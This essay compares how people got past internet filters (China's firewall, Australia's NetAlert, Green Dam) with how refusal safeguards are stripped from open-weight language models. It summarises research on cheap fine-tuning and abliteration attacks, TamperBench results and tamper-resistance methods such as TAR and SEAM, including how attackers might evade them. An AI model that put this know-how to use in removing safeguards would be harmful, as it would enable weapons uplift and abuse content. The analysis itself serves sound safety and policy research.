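The researchers also found 3,431 active airport sites through Telegram advertisements and a scan of web addresses. They call this a conservative minimum, but it is a count of sign-up pages, and one operator may keep several in case the filter blocks some. People in the circumvention community estimate that there are several hundred operators in China.

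Poor performance seldom keeps people from using airports. In tests of 35 airports, the median download ran at about twice the speed of a direct connection to the same foreign server. The remaining obstacles are mostly inconvenience and risk. Seventeen respondents complained that they had to get past the filter to find a service for getting past it. Airports sometimes vanish without warning, so some customers pay for a second one as a backup. Most airports take payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which can identify customers, and customers usually don't know who runs the service.

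Many airports also censor websites. Habib and colleagues tried 368 sensitive websites through 15 airports, and 13 of the airports blocked at least one. Twelve blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, and nine blocked news outlets. Of the 368 sites, 198 were unreachable through at least one airport. The researchers suspect that some operators agree with the government on these subjects and that others hope to attract less attention from it.

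Customers may put up with this because they bought the service for something else. Airports advertise access to Netflix and ChatGPT, and the researchers think that access to political material may be a side effect. This makes the share of people who get past a filter an even less reliable measure of its failure, because someone who pays for an airport and watches Netflix has got past the filter but may never see the news that the government wanted to hide.

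### When a block sends people over the wall

Friction works best on people who don't miss the content it keeps from them. On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland used regularly. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before to the sixth on the day of the block. Roberts believes that people in China downloaded millions of VPNs in response.

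A VPN installed for Instagram also opens everything else the filter blocks. Many of the new users went on to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. Most of the accounts they first followed on Twitter belonged to entertainers and athletes, but APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, from a Stanford center for Asian research, describes how they soon moved on to political material. The Instagram block therefore gave some of China's least political citizens a way to read about the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

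Even so, posts that carried a location suggest that the block cut the number of people using Instagram from China each day by nearly half. Those who stayed had been getting more likes and comments than those who left, so they had more to lose. The block therefore worked mainly against people with a weak Instagram habit.

A crisis can raise demand for VPNs even when nothing new is blocked. Downloads also jumped in 2015 after a chemical explosion in Tianjin, when people were desperate for information. APARC quotes Roberts calling this the "Achilles heel of friction".

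Something similar happened in a democracy in July 2025, when the United Kingdom introduced a different kind of barrier by requiring pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. A VPN can make a British visitor appear to be in another country, and within days VPN apps had risen to the top of Apple's British download chart. The chart is good evidence of a rush, but it ranks apps against one another, so it doesn't measure how many people downloaded VPNs or kept using them.

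These surges mostly fit the tax account. People are willing to get past a filter when it blocks something they already use and can't easily replace, and a sudden block makes them all notice the loss at once. China's filter usually takes much less away from people. Most of them grew up with domestic apps, many don't know the filter exists, and even a free tool for getting past it did not make Beijing students curious about foreign news. Such tools cost about as much each month as a cup of coffee, yet the filter still shapes what most people in China read and watch.

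## What happened to filters installed on users' own computers?

Governments have also tried to put filters on people's own computers. Australia offered free filters to every household in 2007 but closed the scheme after 16 months. In 2009 China ordered computer makers to supply a filter with every new PC, but the order never took effect. People quickly found ways around both countries' software, but most of the evidence points to other reasons for both outcomes.

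### Australia's free filters

Prime Minister John Howard announced the Australian program, NetAlert, in his *Theradio.com.au Weekly Message* on August 10, 2007. It had a budget of A$189 million, including about A$84 million for filters. Families could download a filter or order it on a disc. The software blocked websites on a list kept by the national media regulator, and parents could add their own restrictions.

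Within four days of the filters' release in late August, newspapers were reporting that Tom Wood, a 16-year-old Melbourne schoolboy, had got past one. Higginbottom and Packham (2007), in *Student cracks $84m porn filter*, reported that it took him just over 30 minutes and that he then showed the reporters how to do it in a few clicks. The filter's icon stayed on the screen, so parents would have thought it was still working. After the newspaper asked the government about this, the government added an Australian-made filter called Integard to its website, and Wood got past that one within 40 minutes.

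Helen Coonan, the communications minister, replied that the government had expected children to try this and that its suppliers had contracts to keep updating the software. iTnews' *Coonan says 'better to have filtering than not' after teen hack* reports that she compared filters to seatbelts and said most children who got past them had obtained a parent's administrator password. On September 7 she said checks had found no hack. Desmond (2007), in *Fed*, quotes her explanation that Wood had administrator rights and used software to override the filter's password. She called this a bypass and accepted that other children might have managed it too.

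On Coonan's account, Wood had found no flaw in the filtering itself. That matters to the company that made the filter, but less to parents whose child has administrator rights, because an administrator can change or remove any program on the computer, including the filter. If Coonan was right, a skilled teenager needed 30 minutes on a computer he controlled, and a child with a restricted account might have needed much longer.

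### Why so few Australians used them

By February 2008 Australians had downloaded or ordered 144,088 filters, and the government estimated that about 29,000 were still in use. *Web porn software filter a dud* (Gilmore, 2008) gives the original target as 2.5 million households. Stephen Conroy, communications minister in the Labor government elected in 2007, used the same figure at a hearing the next day and then corrected it to 1.4 million. The filters still in use amounted to only about 2 percent of even the lower target.

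The figures don't show that teenagers had disabled the other 115,000. In a transcript from the Australian Senate (2008), an official explained that the department counted a filter as in use if the computer still contacted the filter company's website, for example to fetch an updated blocklist. A filter that parents had removed because they disliked it would therefore have been counted the same way as one their child had disabled. The official also pointed out that families could choose filters from four companies and that some tried several. In the extreme case where every family tried all four, the 144,088 filters would have gone to only about 36,000 families, most of whom could still have been using one.

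Newspapers called the software an A$84 million filter, using the budget for the whole scheme over several years. According to the Australian Senate's *Answers to Senate Estimates Questions on Notice* (2009), the government had spent A$11.5 million by the middle of 2008, including the website and call center. That is about A$400 for each filter in use that February, excluding advertising.

The government closed the scheme on December 31, 2008, six months early. In iTnews' *NetAlert filters not given a chance*, a representative of the filter vendor Webroot complained that the government had thrown out the whole scheme because one person had breached one product. That explanation is doubtful. Pyburne and Jolly (2014), writing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, report that Conroy was already calling for mandatory filtering by internet providers when Coonan announced the free filters, which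 was before Wood got past one. Once in office, Conroy cited the low uptake as the scheme's failure.

Wood's bypass gave supporters of mandatory filtering an example to cite, and a senator who had long campaigned for it did so immediately. But filtering by internet providers had the same weakness. Although it blocked every address on the regulator's list in a 2009 trial, the trial's report said that a technically competent user could get round it. Labor abandoned that plan too before losing the 2013 election.

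### One bypass for everyone

Wood worried that another child would work out the method and put it online. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought this mattered far more than the 30 minutes Wood took to get past the filter. In *Australian Porn Filter Cracked* (Schneier, 2007), he argued that one smart teenager could write a program that would let everyone else get past it.

In that case, the first break takes the time and skill to find a way through, plus the work of turning it into a program that runs on other people's computers. Each follow-on break takes a download and a few clicks. Suppose 10,000 teenagers want to get past the same filter and each could do it in 30 minutes. Working separately, they would spend 5,000 hours. If one of them spends 40 hours packaging the method and the rest need a minute each to use it, the total falls to about 207 hours. In practice, the saving in skill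 matters even more, because most of the 10,000 could probably never have found the method themselves.

The filter's maker can release an update that stops the bypass program from working, and somebody then has to write a new version. Other people may therefore be able to bypass the filter easily only until the next update. Schneier's argument also applies only to people who want to get past the filter. One reader replied to his post that the software was "a safety railing, not a prison wall". A six-year-old who might come across pornography by accident will not look for a bypass.

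Nobody knows how many Australian children got past the filters. Wood said in February 2008 that teenagers had soon worked out how to do it, but he gave no figures.

### Green Dam

Australian parents had to choose to install a filter, but on May 19, 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told manufacturers to supply one, called Green Dam Youth Escort, with every PC sold from July 1. The notice did not make clear whether manufacturers had to install the software or could include it on a disc. The government paid 40 million yuan for a one-year contract with the developer, Jinhui, so that the public could have the software for free.

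Green Dam's stated purpose was to protect children from pornography. The OpenNet Initiative, a research group that studied internet filtering, found in *China's Green Dam* that the software also blocked political and religious material and monitored what people typed in other programs. Typing the address of a banned religious site into the text editor Notepad made Green Dam close the program. After someone had visited a certain banned news site, typing "e" in the address bar could close the whole browser, because the browser suggested the banned address.

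This sort of monitoring would take a huge amount of computing power on a network, where a few machines would have to inspect everyone's pictures and text. Green Dam spread the work across users' own computers, but did some of it badly. Its image filter was supposed to detect nudity from large areas of skin, but the only picture the OpenNet Initiative saw it block was of a face in a news article.

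Home users with the password could turn off or uninstall Green Dam without a bypass, as Jinhui's founder had confirmed. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, tested the uninstaller and found that it worked but left some records of the user's activity behind. The OpenNet Initiative still expected many people to keep the software, because users tend to leave a new computer's default settings unchanged. Green Dam would thus have relied mostly on friction, much as China's network filter does.

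### Why the ministry backed down

On June 30, the day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the order indefinitely. *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2010) says the reasons were unspecified. By then the ministry faced complaints about the filter's quality and security, and about the order itself and its effect on trade.

Teachers and school administrators who already had Green Dam complained on its official forum that it blocked harmless websites and was a nuisance to update. A June update removed most of the pornography filtering but left the political filtering in place, which the OpenNet Initiative thought was probably a mistake. In August the head of the ministry said that the developers were still fixing bugs and that the government might choose better software. This is some evidence that the software's quality mattered, but officials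 may also have found bugs easier to admit to than public pressure.

In an analysis published on June 11, after less than 12 hours of testing, Wolchok and colleagues reported that any website a Green Dam user visited could take control of the computer. A second flaw could let Jinhui, or someone impersonating it, install malicious software through a blocklist update. Jinhui fixed the website flaw within about two days, but the researchers then found another with the same effect in just over an hour. These flaws endangered the user but did not provide a way past the filter, and they would have been just as serious if Green Dam had recognized pornography perfectly.

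A Beijing lawyer challenged the order because the ministry had held no public hearing. Others objected to spending public money on software that people could uninstall, or asked whether giving one company the whole market broke competition law. An anonymous declaration threatened to sabotage the censorship system. openDemocracy treats the postponement as a victory for China's internet users, but acknowledges that the ministry also faced foreign opposition.

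*U.S. State Dept. Condemns China's Green Dam Filter As Boycott Brews* (Claburn, 2009) reported that American officials formally protested on June 22. Two days later, the US commerce secretary and trade representative sent a joint letter urging China to revoke the Green Dam order. They were concerned about transparency and about World Trade Organization rules that require governments to give notice of such measures, according to a press release from the trade representative's office (USTR, 2009). Foreign manufacturers had little time to comply, and in early June Dell had not yet decided whether to include the software.

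All these complaints reached the ministry within six weeks, so we can't tell from their timing which mattered most. Li and colleagues emphasize the intense international media attention, which spread news of all the complaints.

Circumvention is the least likely reason the order was stopped. The ministry had chosen software with an uninstall option, so it presumably knew that people could remove it. By mid-June a website was hosting instructions for resetting the password, and Jinhui responded by adding that site to Green Dam's blocklist.

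A packaged bypass appeared three months too late to affect the decision. In late September Jon Oberheide, a security researcher at the University of Michigan, released a free program called Dam Burst, which disabled Green Dam in programs that were already running. Oberheide (2009) explained in *Disabling Green Dam with Dam Burst* that the program needed no administrator rights, so it would help people in internet cafes, who could not uninstall the filter themselves.

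Dam Burst was still useful because the ministry had dropped the order only for new PCs. Green Dam stayed on computers in schools, internet cafes and other public places, where users did not control the machine. Dam Burst gave them much of the power that home users already had. It shows how little effort was needed to get around the filter once someone had built the tool, but not how many people used it.

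### What the filters share with weight-level controls

Users of a home filter have the filter on their own computer, just as users of a published model have any control built into its weights. Wolchok and colleagues could download Green Dam for free and test it on their own machine for as long as they liked. Jinhui, its developer, could not see their attempts or lock them out after a failure.

The makers of these filters, unlike the developer of a published model, could update copies that people already had, but this gave them limited power in practice. Jinhui's first security fix reached only people who downloaded a fresh copy of Green Dam, because the company did not send it through the software's update system. Green Dam could fetch new blocklists, but by default it did so only when the user asked. The Australian filters updated themselves until at least the end of the scheme, but only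 when they were switched on. Updates therefore helped families who wanted the filter but had little effect on a teenager who had already disabled it.

The filters were also separate from what they filtered. Removing Green Dam left the browser, the text editor and everything else on the computer intact, so users lost nothing useful. Oberheide pointed out that disabling it made the computer safer, because malicious websites could no longer exploit its flaws. By contrast, someone who removes a trained-in refusal from a model may damage abilities they want to keep. How much protection this risk gives depends on the skill and money that removal takes, and on how well the model works afterwards.

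## How cheaply can trained-in safeguards be removed from open weights?

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can often remove its refusals for a few dollars, and the altered model usually keeps most of its abilities. Researchers have shown this repeatedly since 2023. It is much less clear how much an altered model helps someone do serious harm, because most tests measure whether a model answers rather than whether its answers would work.

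### What refusal training changes

If refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, undoing it should make the model comply more often without changing how much it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge and compliance separately in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. It tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions that were harmless in themselves but covered subjects close to biological weapons. The researchers took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so a refusal could not be mistaken for ignorance. They tested compliance with 283 open-ended requests for help with biological weapons.

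The researchers then removed the safeguards, either by fine-tuning the models on a few dozen examples or by editing the weights directly. The editing method, often called abliteration, needs no training and suppresses a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. Compliance rose from under 5 percent in most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. Knowledge scores hardly changed, still ranging from about 55 percent for the smallest model to 85 percent for the largest.

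Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Direct editing left quality almost unchanged. The risk of damaging a model while removing its refusals therefore depends a lot on the method, which an attacker can choose.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's knowledge score by its compliance rate as a rough measure of danger. A model that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and complies with 5 percent of requests scores 0.04. If compliance rises to 95 percent, the score becomes 0.76. Most of the released models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so someone who tested only those would conclude that large models were no more dangerous than small ones. Once the safeguards were removed, scores rose with size because the larger models answered more questions correctly.

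### The price of removal

Meta had invested heavily in making Llama 2-Chat safe, so the model was an early test of how much refusal training could achieve. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid that work with one GPU and a budget of less than $200, which covered three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and a model from another developer. LoRA reduces the cost of fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Afterwards, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests and did about as well as before on two tests of general ability.

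A year later the price was much lower. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safeguards from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in five minutes for less than $0.50 of rented computing, and from the 70-billion-weight version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the times further. According to the paper, the job had taken hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

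These figures cover only computing. For the first break, somebody also has to collect suitable training examples and know how to fine-tune a model. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or the incentive, and they worry mainly about highly motivated attackers.

Once one person has removed the safeguards, others can do it for even less. *Badllama 3* describes how an attacker could distribute the result as a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people could add to their own copies of the model to remove the refusals immediately. Schneier feared the same kind of sharing with the Australian porn filter, but Meta has no way to send out a fix.

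Refusal training is still easy to undo. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) called it "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the institute's earlier finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo it. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse, found almost no guardrails left on abliterated open-weight models.

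### TamperBench

The early experiments are hard to compare because each research team chose its own models, methods and tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

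Six of the nine methods fine-tune a model on harmful material, and two fine-tune it on harmless text. The ninth interferes with the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. The researchers ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of a model and a fine-tuning method, or 6,720 in all. They ran the ninth method with one fixed configuration because each run took seven or eight times as much computing.

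After each trial, the researchers gave the altered model a set of harmful requests. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. The resulting score, called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing answer. A model's score is the average over its answers, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that it complied with 74 percent of the requests.

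The researchers also limited how much general ability a model could lose. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, and threw out any trial in which the score fell by more than 10 percent, so a model that started at 59 percent had to stay above about 53 percent. They reported the trial with the highest harmfulness score among those that remained.

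Without that limit, the results would have included models that complied with every request but retained little knowledge. Qwen3-8B originally scored 59 percent on the exam. When the researchers chose the most harmful trial of one method regardless of damage, the resulting model scored 18 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten options. Such a model might answer a question about weapons, but its answer would be unreliable.

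Even with the limit, at least one method pushed the harmfulness score of every model, including the five specially trained ones, above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

The choice of fine-tuning method made little difference. The strongest was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to give in to a particular kind of manipulative prompt. It produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81 or 0.82, so an attacker who didn't know about jailbreak-tuning would have done almost as well. Interfering with a running model had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models tested.

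TamperBench also compares a model that had refusal training with one that did not. Llama 3 8B comes in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and a version that Meta trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After deliberate tampering, both refused about 10 percent of the time on average. Meta's extra training made the harmful answers slightly more specific and convincing, presumably because it had made the model better at following instructions of any kind. But among the Qwen3 models, the versions with further training had slightly lower harmfulness scores, so ordinary training does not consistently affect resistance to tampering.

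Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest scores in the study, but it had scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so there was less of a safeguard to remove. The smallest models refused about as often as the larger ones but scored lower because their answers were worse. Using a different automated judge lowered the average for the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B under deliberate tampering from 0.85 to 0.76.

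Reporting the best of 40 trials is a fair measure of what a determined attacker could achieve, since an attacker can also try different settings on a private copy and keep the one that works. Even at $10 a run, 20 times what *Badllama 3* reported for a model of this size, 40 runs would cost only $400.

Larger models seem to be no safer. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on two of them, with 30 trials for each method:

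| Model | Plain harmful fine-tuning | Strongest jailbreak-tuning method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | Not part of this comparison |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | Not tested |

The researchers call these results preliminary, and two models are too few to show that greater size makes tampering more effective. Still, the results give reason to doubt that size alone protects a model.

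Developers might have made refusals harder to remove since Llama 3 was released in 2024. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) compares newer Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and finds that removal has not become uniformly harder. In four of the eight models in the main study, a design feature left the edits incomplete, so a model can look more resistant to one kind of edit for reasons unrelated to its safety training. The researchers flagged this as a possible distortion and ran a corrected version of the method on those four models.

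### Losing a safeguard by accident

People who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found this with ordinary, widely used training data, though the effect was smaller than with harmful data. TamperBench found the same pattern with text from books that contained no harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning, the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering.

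The 0.35 figure probably overstates what a typical company would see, because the researchers again picked the most harmful of 40 trials, while a company adapting a model to its own documents would pick the settings that worked best for them. But the company may never check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, since refusals have little to do with the job it wants done.

The harm may reach people outside the company. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that someone who fine-tunes a model in good faith may then publish it or sell access to it. Someone who wants to misuse the model could then get a version with weakened refusals without tampering with it themselves. Filters on home computers had no real equivalent, because installing a new word processor did not weaken a filter like Green Dam.

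Closed models can lose their safeguards in the same way if their developers let customers fine-tune them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues experimented on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as Llama 2. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights would address only one route to the problem and leave the underlying weakness in place. The weakness would remain, but open and closed models call for different remedies. A company that hosts fine-tuning can screen the training data, which the developer of a published model cannot do. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can get past such screening by disguising harmful data.

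### Does a compliant model give real help?

A high StrongREJECT score shows that a model gives specific and convincing answers to harmful requests, but not that the answers are correct. Fluent but wrong instructions could score well, and they might slow down the person who followed them.

For some harms, a model's knowledge and reliability hardly matter, because the output itself does the damage. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Someone who wants such images only needs the model to comply, not to understand chemistry or give reliable advice.

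Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are different, because a person still has to do something difficult with the model's answer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines uplift as the extra ability that a non-expert gains from a model compared with public tools alone. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing how well one group does with access to a model and another does without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the methods for assessing misuse immature and often opaque. Some of the secrecy is deliberate, since publishing the details could be dangerous, but it makes the findings hard for outsiders to check.

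TamperBench's limit on lost ability only partly closes this gap. When a model's exam score fell by at least 10 percent, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by at least as much. Scores on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to exam scores, so a tampered model could stay within the limit and still have become worse at biology.

Developers have published little about what their open models can do after deliberate tampering. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for this. OpenAI ran such tests before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training equipment and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first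 trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact.

The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Removing the refusals made a large difference on one biology test, which asked for long written answers about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the modified one beat the expert baseline. But the modified model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after specific training for that task. It beat OpenAI's own closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and lost on the others. The two were about equal on tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit.

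Removing refusals did not improve gpt-oss's hacking performance, because the model had not refused the test tasks. Extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, within the margin of error. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general failings, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which removing refusals does not fix.

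OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The conclusion calls for some caution because OpenAI set the threshold itself and wanted to release the model. In its favor, the company used its best training methods on the attacker's side. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better, including more varied training data and more elaborate tools.

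The study distinguishes making a model willing to comply with harmful requests, which can cost a few dollars, from making it substantially more capable, which is a much bigger project. Even with far greater resources, OpenAI did not manage to improve its model's hacking abilities that much. An attacker with little money therefore gets roughly the abilities that the developer put into the model, and those abilities are growing. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that a series of releases could reach it without any one of them seeming like a big step.

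Open models have advanced considerably since then. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI needed little effort to get past safeguards. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

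The same month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. On 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it refused none but never achieved the most serious outcome, control over what code the software runs. The strongest comparison models achieved this on an average of 20 tasks.

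AISI and its American counterpart tested these models as their developers released them. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate what the open models can do, because it did not try to draw out their full capabilities. Removing safeguards would probably add little to the hacking scores, since the models seldom refuse hacking tasks anyway. It could raise biology scores much more, since gpt-oss gained most in biology once it stopped refusing.

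## Can training make safeguards resist removal?

Developers designed refusal training for users who type harmful requests. Tamper-resistant training is meant to also hold up against people who can change the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods in the past few years, and some make a safeguard harder to remove. But every method that outsiders have tested thoroughly has failed, and the best-known one also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks.

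Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the examples in its training data. The *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction.

### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts it each time so that the same attack would achieve less.

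The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to be hard to remove. For dangerous knowledge, the safeguard is a form of unlearning, further training that tries to make a model lose what it knows about a subject. The developer then repeats the following cycle 750 times. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how much of the dangerous ability the copy has regained, changes the original weights in a way that should leave the next attacked copy less dangerous, and deletes the copy. It also checks that the original still handles harmless text as it did before.

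In simplified notation, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ · E[H(attack(θ))] + μ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different simulated attacks. H measures the harm left after the attack, and R measures the damage to ordinary ability. R combines the usual loss on harmless text with the distance between the model's internal activity on that text and what it was before this stage of training. The numbers λ and μ set how much H and R count. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used λ = 4 and μ = 1.

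Minimizing H exactly would require tracing how every original weight affected the outcome of 64 further training steps, which is impractical. TAR approximates this: it computes which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original.

The choice of H matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues took the obvious option of making the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then fell quickly, so the attack still worked. They got better results by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in a dangerous text, and this resistance eventually held for all 64 simulated steps.

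They tested the result on WMDP, an exam of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on specialist knowledge closely related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. They attacked the biology version of the model in 26 ways and the other two versions in 24, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
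| Undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method, average after attacks | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| TAR, after the most effective attack | 68% | 38% | 36% |

On average, TAR kept the model's scores close to guessing, while the earlier method lost nearly all of its effect. But the biology results varied widely, with 18 of the 26 attacks leaving the model at 30 percent or less and six bringing it above 50 percent. An attacker who tried all 26 on a private copy would end up with a model that scores 68 percent, almost as high as the undefended one. TAR did better in chemistry and hacking, though the undefended model scored lower in those subjects, so there was less to recover.

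TAR helped much less with refusals. After tampering, manipulative prompts got harmful answers from the ordinary refusal-trained model 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 64 percent for TAR.

### SEAM

Someone who removes a safeguard normally wants to keep the model's other abilities. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) try to make that impossible with SEAM, a method that prepares a model so that training it on harmful material also ruins those abilities. Peter Henderson and colleagues had proposed self-destructing models in 2023, but more intensive attacks defeated them.

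SEAM compares two gradients. One, h, comes from harmful examples, and the other, b, from harmless ones. SEAM looks for the weights that minimize

U(θ) + α · P(θ) + β · cos(h, b)

The last term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed, so minimizing it pushes the gradients toward opposite directions. U is low when the model is bad at imitating harmful answers, which means an attacker has to train it for longer and does more damage in the process. P is low when the model refuses harmful requests.

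A model with only two weights shows how the trap works. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the benign gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. An attacker takes a small step of size s against the harmful gradient, which changes the weights by (−s, 0). To a close approximation, the effect on each loss is the step multiplied by the gradient, coordinate by coordinate:

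- Harmful loss: (−s × 1) + (0 × 0) = −s
- Benign loss: (−s × −0.8) + (0 × 0.6) = +0.8s

The model gets better at harmful tasks by s and worse at benign ones by 0.8s. If the benign gradient had been (0.8, 0.6), the same step would have improved performance on both.

The example also shows how an attacker might avoid the trap. A step of the same size in the direction (−0.6, −0.8) lowers the harmful loss by 0.6s and leaves the benign loss roughly unchanged. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, some steps lower the harmful loss without raising the benign loss, and a real model has billions of weights and therefore far more possible directions. Wang and colleagues tried some attacks that also protected ordinary ability and report that SEAM withstood them. They leave attacks designed specifically to avoid the trap for future research.

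SEAM's developers report impressive results. In one test, they trained SEAM on seven of 14 categories of harmful material, using the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and attacked it with the other seven at five strengths. They scored both harmfulness and ability from 0 to 100.

| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
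| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second weakest | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack left the SEAM model scoring close to chance on some tests. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. By that standard the weakest attack narrowly succeeded here, although the SEAM model was still much less harmful than the undefended model after the same attack.

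Self-destruction is also a smaller setback for an attacker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues found that a ruined model is very hard to restore, but the attacker can go back to the file they downloaded and try again with different settings. Some safes jam permanently when a burglar drills in the wrong place, which works because the burglar can't copy the safe first.

### Circuit breaking

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, retrains the model so that its representation of harmful material points in a direction unrelated to the original one. This disrupts the processing that would otherwise lead to a harmful answer.

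Circuit breaking does little harm to ordinary conversation. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, a model scored 8.0 for conversation with circuit breaking and 8.1 without it, while TAR lowered the score to 6.3. Circuit breaking also resisted manipulative prompts, but not fine-tuning. After tampering, the prompts succeeded 84.8 percent of the time, more often than against the ordinary refusal-trained model.

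### What outside testers found

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published a retest of TAR and of RepNoise, a method that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material toward random noise. They tested the developers' released models, using only the kinds of attack the developers said their methods could withstand.

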